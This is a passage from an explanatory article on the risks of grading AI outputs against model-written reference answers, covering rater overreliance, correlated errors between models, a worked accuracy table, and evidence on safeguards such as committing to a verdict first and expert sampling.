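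Offering alternatives did little to stop raters from following the model's wrong answers. When the model's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% on a set about emotional understanding. On one set of factual questions, showing the candidates lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistant had no search engine for that set, so references written from a model's memory may be especially risky for facts the model needs to look up.

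The raters were answering the questions themselves. A fuller test would have raters grade one model's output beside another model's answer, labelled as the reference, and compare their verdicts with those of raters who saw an expert reference or no reference.

Suggestions from a model can also bias reference answers in that model's favor. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people assigned themes to quotations from community discussions, some with labels suggested by GPT-4. The researchers scored GPT-4's own labels using F1, which penalizes both missed and false labels. The average was 0.47 against the majority labels of people who had worked alone, but the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions saved no time, although annotators who saw them felt more confident. The labels were subjective,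 so the unaided majority is not necessarily right, but a project that tests a model against references that the same model drafted risks inflating its score in a similar way.

### When the reference and the output share a mistake

Suppose a model answers 1,000 true-or-false questions and gets 100 wrong. A second model writes the references and gets 50 wrong. A rater approves every answer that matches the reference. The result depends on how often the two models are wrong about the same question. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of questions that both get wrong is

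p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study pairs of models judging the same claims. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors coincide on 0.5% of questions, but correlated errors can coincide on up to 5%. The middle row of the table uses a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett et al. measured between the outputs of openly available models on false claims.

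| How the errors are related | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | Graded model's apparent accuracy | Answers that differ from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 45 | 86.0% | 140 |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 21 | 29 | 89.2% | 108 |
| Graded model shares every reference error | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 50 |

The rater gives the right verdict on 95% of answers in every row, because the rater is wrong exactly when the reference is wrong. The direction of the mistakes differs between rows. Independent errors make the graded model's accuracy look lower than its true 90%, while fully shared errors make it look higher. Fully shared errors are also harder to catch, because if an expert reviewed every answer that differed from the reference, 50 wrong answers would get through, compared with 5 when errors are independent.

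Language models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also graded models using another model's answers as the key. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of stronger ones.

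Using a model from another family to write the references is only a partial remedy for shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from the models' internal activity, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 instead of 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the activity. Each model's accuracy mattered as well as how different the two were.

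Some shared errors can be detected without an expert. If two models both accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and its opposite, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so this check misses the error.

Human raters are more independent of a model than a second model is. In the 2026 experiment with candidate answers, unaided raters' errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while the two models' errors correlated at 0.60. Showing raters a model's answer first could make them less independent.

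### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

One way to protect raters' own judgement is to have them record a verdict before they see the model's answer. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own judgement. Wrong support affected their judgements. According to *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on evaluation methods, people who saw the system's assessment first usually went along with it even when it was wrong.

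*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that, in one-off decisions, making people commit to a judgement first or withholding information from them reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations did. But three measures of this kind failed among 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. A first verdict also helps little if the rater is guessing, as many would be on the lease question. It is most useful as a record, because the project can send an item to an expert if the rater changes the verdict after seeing the reference.

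Showing raters evidence without a verdict has more direct support for factual grading, from Si and colleagues and from Jain and colleagues. People also seem to want the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI fact-checker's verdicts. They rated the underlying documents as the most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had a written explanation. A project could therefore ask a model for quotations and sources instead of a reference answer.

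This takes time, and the evidence may be incomplete. The ten passages in the Wikipedia experiment contained everything needed to verify a claim only 81.5% of the time. Evidence also helps less with questions like the tenant's, where the rater needs to know how several rules fit together.

None of these experiments tested having an expert check a sample of references, so the case for it is based on arithmetic. The sample has to include answers that match the reference, because only those can share its errors. In the last row of the table, 50 of the 950 matching answers are wrong, so a random sample of 100 of them would contain about five errors. At a correlation of 0.25, a random sample of 100 from the 892 matching answers would contain two or three.

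Experts can be misled too. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers used AI labels to help them make teaching decisions. When the label was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and crowd workers 75.5%. An expert who checks a model's draft should therefore work out the answer, or at least list the facts it must contain, before reading the draft.
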